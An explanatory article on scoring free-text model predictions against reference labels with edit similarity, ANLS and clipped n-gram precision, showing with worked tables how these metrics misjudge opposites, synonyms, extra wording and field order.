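# Scoring free-text predictions against reference labels with edit distance, n-gram precision and BLEU

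## What the scores compare and where they came from

A text-similarity score measures how closely one piece of text matches another. Researchers and engineers use such scores to grade language models on hundreds or thousands of inputs. For each input, such as a sentence to translate or a customer's email, the model writes an answer as free text, and a program compares it with a correct answer written in advance. The program returns a number, usually between 0 and 1, and the results for all the inputs become the model's grade. Common choices are edit similarity, which depends on how many characters must change to turn one text into the other; n-gram precision, which depends on how many words and phrases the texts share; and BLEU, which combines several n-gram precisions and lowers the result when the answer is too short.

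People now use these scores to grade short labels with a fixed format, but the scores were invented for other purposes. This mismatch causes much of their odd behaviour on labels.

### Predictions, labels and tokens

The *prediction* is the text a model produced for one item (translation researchers say "candidate" or "hypothesis"). The *reference label*, or reference for short, is the text that counts as the correct answer for that item. In a made-up task, a company wants a model to sort its support tickets, and the reference label for one ticket is "category billing priority high". This label has 4 words and 30 characters, including spaces. The words "category" and "priority" appear in every label of this task. "Billing" and "high" are the values of two *fields*, the slots that a model can fill correctly or incorrectly.

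Daniel Braun, in RetroEval's *Proceedings of the 1st Symposium on Natural Language Generation Evaluations* (2026), describes a similar real system, built for a broker of energy contracts that received up to 1,200 customer emails a day. The software gave each email one of six topics and one of three priorities. Braun's classifiers picked from a closed list, so grading them only required counting right and wrong picks. A language model that writes its answer as text can return any text, including the right words inside a full sentence, a misspelt value, or a category that nobody defined, so the program that grades it has to compare strings.

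The strictest comparison is *exact match*, which gives 1 if the prediction and the reference are identical and 0 otherwise. The other scores give partial credit by comparing smaller units. Edit similarity counts characters, and the word-based scores count *tokens*, usually words and punctuation marks. The rule for splitting text into tokens can change a word-based score a lot. Suppose the model writes "category: billing; priority: high". If the program splits only at spaces, it gets four tokens, "category:", "billing;", "priority:" and "high", and only the last occurs in the reference, so the share of matching tokens is 0.25. If it separates the punctuation, four of the seven tokens match, a share of 0.57. If it deletes the punctuation first, all four remaining tokens match, and the share is 1.

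An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive tokens. The reference label has four 1-grams (its words), three 2-grams ("category billing", "billing priority", "priority high"), two 3-grams and one 4-gram, the whole label. A text of m tokens has m − n + 1 n-grams, so short texts have few or no long n-grams.

*Precision* is the share of the prediction's tokens, or n-grams, that occur in the reference. *Recall* is the share of the reference's tokens that occur in the prediction. Four predictions for the billing ticket show how far these measures can part:

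| Prediction | Exact match | Precision | Recall | Fields right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| category billing priority high | 1 | 4/4 | 4/4 | 2 of 2 |
| category billing priority low | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1 of 2 |
| billing high | 0 | 2/2 | 2/4 | 2 of 2 |
| the category is billing and the priority is high | 0 | 4/9 | 4/4 | 2 of 2 |

The prediction "category billing priority low" is the only one with a wrong value, yet it scores higher than the full sentence on precision (0.75 against 0.44) and higher than "billing high" on recall (0.75 against 0.5). Exact match gives all three predictions the same score.

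A program can get one score for a whole test set by scoring each pair of prediction and reference and averaging the scores, or by adding up the counts over all pairs and dividing once. Suppose two tickets share the billing label, and the model answers one with "billing high" and the other with the nine-word sentence. The precisions are 1 and 0.44, with an average of 0.72. Pooling the counts gives 2 + 4 = 6 matches among 2 + 9 = 11 tokens, or 0.55. Pooling gives long predictions more weight, and a pair with no matches lowers the pooled score only a little. *Corpus BLEU* pools the counts of a whole test set, and *sentence BLEU* scores a single pair.

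### From error-correcting codes to machine translation

Edit distance is the oldest of these tools and began in the theory of sending messages over unreliable lines. *Levenshtein Distance, Sequence Comparison and Biological Database Search* traces it to R. W. Hamming, who measured the distance between two strings of 0s and 1s by counting the positions at which they differ. That count works when transmission corrupts symbols but doesn't lose or add any. In 1965 Vladimir Levenshtein extended Hamming's results to lost and added letters, in a Russian paper that appeared in English a year later. Levenshtein's distance is the smallest number of single-letter substitutions, insertions and deletions needed to turn one string into the other. For example, "billing" and "biling" differ at every position from the fourth on, because the missing "l" shifts the remaining letters, but the Levenshtein distance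 between them is 1.

The algorithms dictionary from NIST, the US standards agency, gives "edit distance" as another name for this measure and lists it under string matching with errors. *Improved algorithms for approximate string matching (extended abstract)* names computational biology, text processing, pattern recognition and signal processing among the fields that need such matching. The usual version counts each operation as 1, and weighted versions allow other values.

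Speech recognition applied edit distance to words instead of letters. Its *word error rate* is the smallest number of word substitutions, insertions and deletions needed to turn the machine's transcript into the correct one, divided by the number of words in the correct one. For "category billing priority low" against the billing label, that is 1/4, or 0.25. The measure suits speech because a recording has essentially one correct transcript, and it suits structured labels for the same reason.

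BLEU was designed for translation, where a sentence can have several correct versions. Researchers at IBM devised the score in 2001, and Papineni, Roukos and colleagues presented it in *BLEU* in July 2002. Human evaluation of machine translation was expensive and could take weeks or months, while developers changed their systems daily and wanted to know at once whether a change had helped. The name is short for "bilingual evaluation understudy" because the score was meant to stand in for skilled judges when someone needed a quick or frequent check. Its premise was that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. The researchers modelled the score on word error rate but allowed for several references per sentence and legitimate differences in word choice and word order. BLEU therefore counts matching n-grams wherever they occur in the sentence.

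BLEU also leaves out recall because it allows several references. Papineni and colleagues give the example of a sentence that can be correctly translated as "I always do", "I invariably do" or "I perpetually do". The output "I always invariably perpetually do" contains more of the reference words than "I always do", but is plainly worse. Recall over all references would favour the worse sentence, so they replaced it with a penalty for short output. With a single reference label, recall is a simple fraction, as in the table above, and this workaround is unnecessary.

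Papineni and colleagues intended BLEU to score a whole corpus. Their test set held about 500 sentences from 40 news stories, and they pooled the n-gram counts across sentences. In a footnote they warn that scores on individual sentences will often differ from human judgement. For example, a system that writes "East Asian economy" scores poorly on the longer n-grams if every reference reads "economy of East Asia". They expected such mismatches to average out over a corpus, because all systems are scored the same way and the references come from translators with different styles. The score also depends on the number of references. One human translator scored 0.3468 against four references and only 0.2571 against two, so a BLEU score means little without that number.

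"BLEU: a Method for Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation" also tests scoring with a single reference. It picks one of the four reference translations at random for each of the 40 stories and scores the systems again, and the ranking stays the same. It concludes that a single reference may be enough if the test corpus is big and the references do not all come from the same translator.

Scoring labels one pair at a time meets neither condition. There is only one reference, four words long, and its wording never varies. A model that tends to answer in full sentences loses the same credit on every ticket, so even a large test set will not average the loss away. Allowing for legitimate variation is also inappropriate here, because "low" is never another way of writing "high", whereas a translator may correctly write either "ensures" or "guarantees". The label also contains only one 4-gram,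 so a single wrong word reduces BLEU's 4-gram match count to zero.

### How common the scores still are

String scores have spread despite this. In *NLG Evaluation* (2026), a short history of the field, Ehud Reiter of the University of Aberdeen recalls that none of the 25 papers at the 1990 conference on language generation contained a structured quantitative test. By 2010 reviewers expected BLEU in a translation paper and ROUGE, a related family of overlap scores, in a paper on summaries. In *nlg evaluation 2025 vs 2015* (2025), a blog post about evaluation a decade ago, he mentions a senior researcher who agreed that the metrics did not mean much but used them anyway because they made it easy to publish and win grants.

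Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) give the fullest recent count in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*. They collected 14,171 papers from four language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025, used three language models to extract how each paper evaluated its output, and checked samples by hand. They then analysed in detail 3,334 papers on the 30 most common tasks that produce open-ended text. BLEU appears in 2,384 papers, ROUGE in 1,838 and exact match in 701. These totals must refer to the wider set of 8,019 papers on generating text or other output, since only 226 of the 3,334 use exact match. On that basis, about 30 percent of papers use BLEU and about 23 percent use ROUGE. In translation, the task BLEU was designed for, the share of papers reporting it fell from 88.6 percent in 2020 to 61.8 percent in 2025.

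More papers now use a second language model as a judge, which reads an answer and grades it. Among the 3,334 papers, the share with such a judge rose from under 1 percent before 2023 to 46 percent in 2025, while the share with human evaluation fell from 51 to 43 percent. About 95 percent of papers still report an automatic metric, so papers have mostly added judges to the older scores rather than replacing them.

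The size of that rise is uncertain. In the RetroEval volume, Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek searched 24,291 papers for keywords and found judges in only 19 papers from 2023, 109 from 2024 and 224 from 2025. Based on their figures for human evaluation, the 2025 count is about one in eight of that year's papers. They also found no decline in human evaluation over the past decade. Yang and colleagues designed their extraction to miss as little as possible, and almost all its mistakes were false positives. Schmidtová and colleagues instead tuned their search to avoid false positives, and they call their counts of methods a lower bound. The true number of papers using judges is therefore probably between the two estimates. Both groups found that automatic metrics dominate.

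Yang and colleagues excluded tasks whose output a program can check for correctness, but they did look at which metrics researchers use for them. These findings may be the most relevant part of their work for grading labels, because a ticket label is much more like the output of these tasks than like a translation. In semantic parsing, which turns a sentence into a formal expression of its meaning, the most common metrics were exact match (36 percent of papers) and accuracy (29 percent). For generating database queries, the most common was execution accuracy, which measures whether the query returns the right result. BLEU was not among the top three metrics for either task.

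### What speaks for string scores

Edit distance, n-gram precision and BLEU can be computed for thousands of pairs in moments on an ordinary computer, without paying annotators or querying a model. Schmidtová and colleagues want more human evaluation but still call automatic metrics a structural necessity, because nobody can have people judge the output after every change to a system.

These scores can also be checked by hand. A reader can recount the precision of 3/4 for "category billing priority low" and see that "low" is the word that didn't match. A language model's grade of 7 out of 10 can't be checked this way, and the model behind it may change or disappear. Schmidtová and colleagues found that about half of the 2025 papers that relied on a language-model judge without any human evaluation used OpenAI models available only through the company's own service, and they doubt that others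 could reproduce such results.

A string score gives the same number for the same two texts every time, as long as everyone splits the texts into tokens the same way. Two teams that handle colons and semicolons differently can report scores of 0.25 and 1 for the same answer.

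## Character-level edit similarity

Edit similarity compares two texts one character at a time, so it needs no rule for splitting text into tokens. The program must still convert the number of edits into a score between 0 and 1, and programmers do this in several ways that often share a name. For the answers "12" and "26", one common version returns 0 and another returns 0.5.

### Computing the distance

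The Levenshtein distance counts insertions, deletions and substitutions. NIST lists the English title of Levenshtein's paper as *Binary codes capable of correcting deletions, insertions, and reversals*. A reversal changes a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0, which is the binary case of a substitution. Swapping two neighbouring letters is not a single operation, so typing "hihg" for "high" counts as two edits.

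There are far too many ways of editing one word into another to try them all. The standard method works out the distances between the beginnings of the two words, shortest first, and builds each distance from the ones before it. Computer scientists call this dynamic programming. Write D(i, j) for the distance between the first i letters of one word and the first j letters of the other. Then:

- D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j, because turning i letters into nothing takes i deletions, and building j letters from nothing takes j insertions.
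- If the i-th letter of the first word equals the j-th letter of the second, D(i, j) = D(i − 1, j − 1).
- Otherwise, D(i, j) is 1 plus the smallest of D(i − 1, j), D(i, j − 1) and D(i − 1, j − 1). These three stand for a deletion, an insertion and a substitution.

Take "hypertension" and "hypotension". The first means high blood pressure and the second low blood pressure, so a model that confuses them has made a serious mistake. The part of the table that matters covers the beginnings "hypert" and "hypot":

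| | (nothing) | h | y | p | o | t |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| h | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| y | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| p | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| e | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| r | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| t | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The diagonal stays at 0 through the shared letters "hyp". In row e, column o, the letters differ. The neighbours above, to the left and diagonally up are 1, 1 and 0, so the cell gets 1 + 0 = 1, which corresponds to replacing "e" with "o". In row r, column o, the neighbours are 1, 2 and 1, so the cell gets 1 + 1 = 2. In the bottom right corner both letters are "t", so the cell copies the 2 diagonally above it. The remaining six letters, "ension", are the same in both words, so the last cell of the full table is also 2, which is the edit distance. Tracing the choices backwards gives two equally short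 edit sequences. One replaces "e" with "o" and deletes "r", and the other deletes "e" and replaces "r" with "o".

The full table has 12 × 11 = 132 cells, excluding its borders, and the computation grows with the product of the two string lengths. Textbooks usually credit the method to Robert Wagner and Michael Fischer, who published it in 1974. The *Non-Metric Space Library Manual* (2015) notes that several researchers discovered it independently, in fields including speech recognition and computational biology.

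### Turning a distance into a score

A raw edit distance means little without the length of the texts, because an error of 48 characters is about a tenth of a 500-character provision but about half of a 100-character one. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CLAW*, asked ten language models to recite provisions of Chinese statutes and compared the results with the official wording. Their appendix gives the formula for dividing the distance by the length of the longer text, but the results they report are raw averages. The best model, Doubao-1.5-Pro, was off by 47.8 characters on average, which they interpret as roughly one wrong character in eleven. That would require an average text of about 526 characters, but the paper doesn't give the average length, and one of the provisions it quotes has only 14 characters in Chinese.

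Averaging raw edit distances can hide which kind of mistake a model makes. Suppose one model gets every character of a 14-character provision wrong, and another makes 14 single-character errors in a 500-character provision. Both have a raw distance of 14. Dividing each distance by the provision's length and subtracting the result from 1 gives similarities of 0 and 0.97.

Long wrong answers distort the raw average in the other direction. In a side experiment with web search, Xu and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 for the 14-character provision, which forbids using public money to trade securities. The model returned an outdated article on company takeovers, more than 200 characters long. That answer adds as much to a raw average as about 200 one-character errors in other provisions, while a normalised average counts it as one wrong answer.

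Raw distance does suit some purposes. Anton, in *normalizing the edit distance*, an answer on a programmers' forum, suggests it for measuring how much a document has changed since its last version, and a normalised distance for judging whether one word is a misspelling of another. Grading a label is closer to the misspelling case. For two strings of lengths m and n with Levenshtein distance d, three ways of normalising are common:

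- Longer string: similarity = 1 − d / max(m, n). The distance can never exceed the longer length, so the score runs from 0 to 1.
- Sum of lengths: similarity = 1 − d / (m + n). This score never reaches 0 for two non-empty strings. "High" and "low" have no letter in common, yet they score 1 − 4/7 = 0.43.
- Insertions and deletions only: a substitution now counts as two edits, a deletion and an insertion, and the program divides the new distance by m + n. The result equals 2L / (m + n), where L is the largest number of letters that the two strings share in the same order, with gaps allowed.

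The `ratio` function in the Python package Levenshtein returns the insertion-and-deletion score, not the longer-string version that the package's name might suggest. The `ratio` function in RapidFuzz returns the same score on a scale of 0 to 100. *A Normalized Levenshtein Distance Metric* (Li and Liu, 2007, often cited by their given names as Yujian and Bo) proposes a fourth version, in which the distance is 2d / (m + n + d). One minus that distance gives a similarity.

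| Pair | Longer string | Sum of lengths | Insert and delete | Li and Liu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| hypertension / hypotension | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| billing / filing | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| billing / The category is billing. | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| 12 / 26 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

With a pass mark of 0.9, a grader that divides by the sum of the lengths would accept "hypotension" for "hypertension", while a grader that uses one of the other versions would reject it. A threshold tuned on one version therefore can't be reused for another.

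Published work mixes the versions up too. *Where is this coming from?* (Nourbakhsh, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) criticises edit similarity as a way of grading answers about scanned documents. It explains the score by comparing "apple" with "app1e", where the digit 1 replaces the "l". One edit in five characters gives 0.8, so the paper divides by the length of the longer string. But its table gives "26" a score of 0.5 where the right answer is "12". The paper's own definition gives 0, while the versions that use m + n give 0.5. The criticism still stands after this correction, because the other examples support it.

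A distance is a *metric* if it satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that going from A to C directly is never longer than going through B, along with some simpler rules. Plain Levenshtein distance is a metric, but dividing it by the longer string's length can violate the triangle inequality. Going from "ab" to "aba" takes one edit in three characters, or 0.33, and going from "aba" to "ba" adds another 0.33, for a total of 0.67. Going directly from "ab" to "ba" takes two edits in two characters, or 1. Dividing by the sum of the lengths fails on the same strings, with 0.5 for the direct route and 0.4 for the route through "aba". Li and Liu's distance gives 0.67 for both routes.

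An older proposal, by Marzal and Vidal in 1993, divides the cost of an edit sequence by its number of steps, counting unchanged letters as steps, and takes the lowest ratio that any sequence gives. Turning "ab" into "ba" by deleting "a", keeping "b" and adding "a" takes two edits in three steps, which is again 0.67. *The Normalized Edit Distance with Uniform Operation Costs is a Metric* (2022) proved that this distance is a metric when every edit costs the same, which had been an open question for years.

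These results matter mostly for search programs, which use the triangle inequality to skip comparisons. Even there, the *Non-Metric Space Library Manual* reports that violations are infrequent when string lengths vary little. A grader compares each prediction only with its own reference, so violations in the longer-string version don't affect grading. That version is also the easiest to compute by hand, and the scores below use it unless the text names another.

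### Where the score misleads

Edit similarity compares the spelling of labels, which has little to do with their meaning. Many medical and technical opposites differ only in a prefix, so they share most of their letters. "Hypotension" scores 0.83 against "hypertension". "Increase" and "decrease" differ in two letters out of eight and score 0.75. "Unsafe" adds two letters to "safe" and scores 1 − 2/6 = 0.67. Other opposites, such as "high" and "low", share no letters and score 0. Two models that make equally bad mistakes can therefore get very different scores because of the wording of the labels.

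Synonyms cause the reverse error, a low score for a correct answer. If a model answers "high blood pressure" and the reference label is "hypertension", turning one into the other takes 16 edits, and the longer string has 19 characters. The score is therefore 0.16, about a fifth of the score for the opposite diagnosis. "Invoice" for "billing" scores 0.14.

Some papers nevertheless present edit similarity as a measure of meaning. *ViInfographicVQA* (2025), a benchmark of questions about Vietnamese infographics, describes its version as crediting near-matches and penalising answers with the wrong meaning. This is fair as long as wrong answers are spelled differently from right ones, as they often are when the answers are names or phrases from a picture. *From Reasoning Depth to Reasoning Breadth* (2026), which asks models to find the concept that links several clues, uses edit similarity alongside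 a comparison of word vectors to judge how close a wrong guess is in meaning. There is less reason to expect similar spelling to indicate similar meaning when the answer is a guessed concept, so the word vectors are the better guide.

Edit similarity is especially unreliable for numbers. Nourbakhsh and colleagues take a question from a document about iron in food, whose correct answer is "up to 12 milligrams". The answer "up to 12 mgs" gives the right quantity but scores 0.63 (their table prints 0.58) because it lacks seven of the 19 characters. The garbled answer "up to 1z milligrams" scores 0.95 because only one character is wrong. Similarly, "1.2" scores 0.67 against "12" despite the misplaced decimal point.

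Extra wording lowers the score of a correct answer, often below that of a wrong one. Against the reference "billing", the sentence "The category is billing." needs 17 deletions from its 24 characters, so it scores 7/24 = 0.29. The wrong word "filing" needs two edits and scores 0.71. When a prediction contains the whole reference plus extra text, the similarity is the reference's length divided by the prediction's, so a 70-character sentence that ends in "billing" scores 0.10.

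A change of word order lowers the score nearly as much, because the method has no operation for moving a word. Turning "high billing" into "billing high" takes at least ten edits, even though the words are the same. Each string has twelve characters, so the similarity is 1 − 10/12, or about 0.17.

How much one edit lowers the score depends on the length of the label. One wrong letter lowers it by 0.33 for a three-letter label, 0.14 for "billing" and 0.03 for the 30-character label "category billing priority high". A harmless typo in a short label can therefore lower the score more than a serious error in a long one. For example, "The device is not safe to use." scores 0.87 against "The device is safe to use." because "not" and its space are only 4 of 30 characters. When labels follow a fixed format, the words they all share also add length, which raises the scores of wrong labels.

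### Repairs

The simplest fix is to clean both strings before comparing them. "BILLING" scores 0 against "billing" because the comparison treats capital and lowercase letters as different characters. *InfographicVQA* (2021), a benchmark of questions about English infographics, converts both answers to lowercase for this reason. Removing spaces and full stops from the ends raises "billing." from 0.88 to 1. But cleaning raises "The category is billing." only from 0.29 to 0.30, and it does not change the scores of the opposites.

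Cleaning can also remove real differences. In the table of foods that Nourbakhsh and colleagues reproduce, enriched farina has "12." milligrams of iron and egg yolk has "1.2". Deleting all punctuation turns both into "12".

Another easy fix is to change the model's output instead of the score. *Unchecked and Overlooked* (2025), which tests whether models can read ticked boxes in scanned forms, tells them not to write a full sentence. This removes the extra wording when the models follow the instruction.

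Three other fixes change how the score is calculated. The table below shows their results on eight answers. The word-level score counts edits of whole words, after lowercasing and removing punctuation. The best-substring score compares the reference with every run of consecutive characters in the prediction and keeps the highest similarity. The cut-off replaces any similarity of 0.5 or less with 0.

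| Reference | Prediction | Correct? | Unrepaired | Word-level | Best substring | Cut-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| hypertension | hypotension | no | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| increase | decrease | no | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| safe | unsafe | no | 0.67 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| billing | filing | no | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| billing | shipping | no | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
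| billing | The category is billing. | yes | 0.29 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| hypertension | high blood pressure | yes | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| billing high | high billing | yes | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.00 |

#### Counting words and searching for the best passage

Word-level distance is the only one of these that gives no credit to any of the five wrong labels. On a one-word label, though, it is the same as exact match, so it also gives no credit for a misspelling such as "biling", and crediting misspellings was the reason for using edit distance. On longer labels it can give partial credit, so "Category billing priority low", with three of four words right, scores 0.75.

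In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) chose word-level distance for much longer texts. They built 713 test cases, each a research paper with a planted error, and asked language models to find the errors. Some papers appear in two cases because two models planted the errors. Each model returned up to ten excerpts from a paper, and a program checked whether any of them matched the passage with the error. Xi and colleagues rejected character-level scores because they are too sensitive to small differences in wording, punctuation and formatting, and take longer to compute. They rejected comparisons of meaning because a paper often makes the same point in several places, and the model has to find the right one. Measures that ignore word order would not distinguish "algorithm A is better than B" from its reverse.

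Their formula has two steps. For two passages x and y, measured in words, the basic similarity is the longer-string version:

S_edit(x, y) = 1 − (word-level distance) / max(|x|, |y|)

A model may return only part of the passage, or the passage with some text around it. So the program also tries every run of consecutive whole sentences s from x and t from y, and keeps the best result:

S(x, y) = max( max over s of S_edit(s, y), max over t of S_edit(x, t) )

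The program counts the error as found if S is greater than 0.5, a threshold set by hand on a few examples to match human judgement.

When the reference is a label, the search helps only if the extra wording is in separate sentences. "Billing. The customer was charged twice." has six words, one of them right, so it scores 0.17 without the search. With the search, the first sentence is scored alone and gets 1. "The category is billing." is a single sentence, so it stays at 0.25 and fails. Xi and colleagues restricted the search to whole sentences because models usually quote whole sentences, and because trying every run of words would take much more computing. When labels and answers are short, the extra computing no longer matters, and a grader could search by words or characters.

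The larger obstacle is that when the grader uses a search, a model can score well by writing a lot. A model that quoted a whole paper would be certain to include the error. Xi and colleagues therefore allow at most ten excerpts, none longer than the longest true one. A label grader would need a similar rule, or the answer "billing, shipping or returns" would get full marks on tickets of all three kinds.

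They also tested the method by hand on 190 cases from 19 papers outside the benchmark. Models had found the planted error in 42 of the cases. Word-level matching detected 79 percent of these, and 69 percent of the matches it reported were genuine. A language model that judged the same excerpts detected 62 percent, and 63 percent of its matches were genuine. The benchmark combines the two methods, counting an error as found when either one reports it. This raised detection to 90 percent, with 68 percent of reported matches genuine. In a later check on 253 cases, the combination agreed with human annotators almost perfectly (0.93 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement).

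One of their examples suggests why the string comparison is useful. Grok 4 had quoted the right passage, but the characters of a formula in it differed from those in the paper's source text. The word-level similarity was 0.62, enough to pass, while the language model judge marked the excerpt as wrong.

Searching by characters completely solves the problem of the full sentence, which scores 1.00 in the table. *Exploring the Capabilities of Large Multimodal Models on Dense Text* (2024) uses a strict form of this idea for models that answer questions about pictures full of text. It found that models often write long answers, and that edit similarity then no longer reflects whether the answer is right. Its score, AccANLS, gives 1 if the reference appears anywhere in the answer and otherwise uses edit similarity.

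Yet "unsafe" contains "safe", so a character-level check gives the opposite label a perfect score. Checking for whole words prevents that, but "not safe" would still pass. The search also raised the score of "shipping" against "billing" from 0.50 to 0.57, because "hipping" is closer to "billing" than the whole word is. The method is reasonable for names and numbers that a model reads off a picture, but dangerous for yes-or-no labels.

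#### The cut-off in document question answering

The cut-off at 0.5 comes from research on reading text in photographs. Biten, Tito and colleagues (2019), in *Scene Text Visual Question Answering*, collected 31,791 questions about 23,038 images, asking for example about the price on a market stall or the destination on a train. A system can understand the question, look at the right sign and still misread a letter or two. Exact match would score that answer 0, so they introduced *Average Normalized Levenshtein Similarity* (ANLS). The program compares the system's answer with every accepted answer. If the normalised distance is below 0.5, the score is one minus that distance; otherwise it is 0. The program keeps the best score for each question and averages these scores over all questions.

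The reason for the threshold is that a system that gets half the characters wrong has probably picked the wrong piece of text, whereas one that gets most of them right has probably misread the correct piece. This works well when the possible pieces of text look different from one another, as street signs usually do, but the values of a label can look very similar. If the reference is "hypertension", a model that answers "hypotension" has chosen the wrong value, but it keeps its score of 0.83 because that is above the threshold, as though it had only misread a few letters.

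In the table, the cut-off removes the credit for "shipping" but does not change the scores of the other four wrong labels. It also reduces the scores of all three correct answers to 0. The cut-off can remove small scores from unrelated labels, but it makes the problem of extra wording worse.

Synonyms are a problem for the questions about photographs too. Biten and colleagues stored one accepted answer for most questions and two for some. When they collected ten new answers to each of 1,000 questions, the majority agreed with the stored answer on 84.1 percent of the questions. On the rest, a system that answered as most people do would have received partial credit or none, depending on how close its spelling was to the stored answer.

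ANLS has since become a common score for questions about scanned documents. *From Reasoning Depth to Reasoning Breadth* uses the name for the plain longer-string similarity without a cut-off, so "high blood pressure" would score 0.16 there and 0 under the original definition. *ANLS* (2024) introduced ANLS\*, which extends the score to lists and to sets of named values. It gives 1 to a list with the right items in a different order, so "high billing" would score 1 if the model returned the two values as separate items and not as a string.

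Other variants treat numbers separately. Nourbakhsh and colleagues require a number to match exactly, apart from changes of scale such as thousands or millions. For an answer that mixes words and numbers, they score the two parts separately and take the harmonic mean, an average that falls to 0 if either part is 0. "Up to 12 mgs" gets 0.74 and "up to 1z milligrams" gets 0, so the better answer scores higher. *Focusing by Contrastive Attention* (2025), a study of how models read images, uses ANLS for documents, but for questions about charts it accepts any number within 5 percent of the correct one. Both rules depend on knowing what type of value is being scored, which edit distance alone doesn't provide.

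Descriptions of the cut-off also differ on how to treat a similarity of exactly 0.5. Biten and colleagues' formula changes it to 0. Nourbakhsh and colleagues, like the paper on dense text, describe a rule that sets only scores below 0.5 to 0, so 0.5 stays. This rarely matters for long answers. But with two-character codes such as the priorities "P1" and "P2", a wrong digit gives a similarity of exactly 0.5, so a model that gets every priority wrong scores 0 under the first rule and 0.5 under the second.

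## Clipped n-gram precision

Edit similarity gives "hypotension" a high score against "hypertension" because the two words share most of their letters. Clipped n-gram precision counts matches of whole words and phrases, so the wrong word earns no credit. Papineni and colleagues call it "modified n-gram precision" and use it as the counting step of BLEU, which combines the precisions for several phrase lengths into one number. Much of BLEU's odd behaviour on short labels already appears in the separate counts.

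### The cap on repeated words

Papineni and colleagues show the weakness of plain precision with the translation "the the the the the the the" and the references "The cat is on the mat" and "There is a cat on the mat". All seven predicted words occur in a reference, so plain precision is 7/7.

Clipped precision treats a reference word as used up once a predicted word has matched it. Ignoring case, "The cat is on the mat" contains "the" twice, so only two of the seven copies in the prediction count, and the clipped precision is 2/7. For the support ticket labeled "category billing priority high", the precision of the answer "billing billing billing billing" drops from 4/4 to 1/4.

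The same rule works for phrases. Let C(g) be the number of times the n-gram g occurs in the prediction, and R(g) the number of times it occurs in the reference. The clipped precision for n-grams of length n is

p_n = Σ min(C(g), R(g)) / Σ C(g)

Both sums run over the distinct n-grams of length n in the prediction. The denominator equals its total number of n-grams. For the prediction that repeats "the", p_2 is 0/6 because neither reference contains "the the".

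With several references, R(g) is the largest count of g in any single reference. One cat sentence contains "the" twice and the other contains it once, so the cap is 2 rather than the sum, 3. Different n-grams can match different references.

A more realistic example from the same paper has three references and an 18-word translation that begins "It is a guide to action which ensures that the military". Only one of its words, "obeys", is missing from all three references, so p_1 is 17/18. Ten of its 17 2-grams match. Most of the others, such as "action which", fail because their words appear in the references but never side by side. A much worse 14-word translation of the same sentence, which includes the phrase "forever hearing the activity guidebook", matches 8 of 14 single words and 1 of 13 2-grams. The better translation's lead is much larger on 2-grams (0.59 against 0.08) than on single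 words (0.94 against 0.57). The better translation also matches 7 of 16 3-grams and 4 of 15 4-grams, while the worse one matches none.

Clipping matters more when there are fewer references. Against the first reference alone, the better translation scores only 12/18. That reference contains "the" once, so two of the translation's three uses no longer count, and it doesn't contain "which", "always" or "of", so those words no longer match either.

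For a whole test set, BLEU pools the clipped counts of all predictions into one precision for each n-gram length. It counts matches within each prediction-label pair first, so a word in one ticket's answer can't match another ticket's label. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues describe the result in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* as an average that weights sentences by number of words.

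### Why the place of an error matters

The table applies the rule to five predictions for the billing ticket, whose reference label is "category billing priority high".

| Prediction | 1-grams | 2-grams | 3-grams | 4-grams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| category billing priority low | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0/1 |
| category refund priority high | 3/4 | 1/3 | 0/2 | 0/1 |
| category refund priority low | 2/4 | 0/3 | 0/2 | 0/1 |
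| priority high category billing | 4/4 | 2/3 | 0/2 | 0/1 |
| category high priority billing | 4/4 | 0/3 | 0/2 | 0/1 |

For the label "category billing priority high", the predictions "category billing priority low" and "category refund priority high" each have one wrong field, but the wrong category lowers 2-gram and 3-gram precision more. A wrong word stops every n-gram that contains it from matching. The last word is in one 2-gram and one 3-gram, and the second word is in two 2-grams and both 3-grams.

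The difference comes from the order of the fields, not their importance. The same model making the same mistakes would get different scores if the company had written its labels as "priority high category billing". A wrong priority would then get 3/4, 1/3, 0/2 and 0/1, and a wrong category would get the higher 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 and 0/1.

When a label has three fields, an error in the middle one lowers 4-gram precision the most. The label "category billing priority high language english" has six words and three 4-grams. If only the language is wrong, two of the 4-grams still match. If only the category is wrong, one matches, and if only the priority is wrong, none do. The single-word precision is 5/6 in all three cases.

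Translation scoring has a reason to reward unbroken runs of words. Papineni and colleagues argue that single-word matches show whether a translation conveys the content, while longer n-gram matches show whether it reads fluently. Their tests on French and Spanish news translated into English support this, with single-word matching the best predictor of human ratings of content and longer n-grams doing better on fluency. A label in a fixed format has no fluency to measure. And because each field always sits in the same place, the effect of position doesn't average out over a large test set, whereas in translation it partly does.

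### Few n-grams, few possible scores

A four-word prediction contains one 4-gram, so its 4-gram precision is either 0 or 1. When the reference label also has four words, this is equivalent to exact match. The 3-gram precision can be 0, 0.5 or 1. In the 18-word translation, one more matching 4-gram raises p_4 by 1/15, or about 0.07.

The range is even narrower when a model follows the format, because it always writes "category" and "priority" correctly and only the two values can be wrong. The four possible outcomes are then a perfect score and the first three rows of the table. Counting correct fields would give three outcomes (two, one or none). The n-grams also distinguish which field is wrong when only one is, but a program could report that directly.

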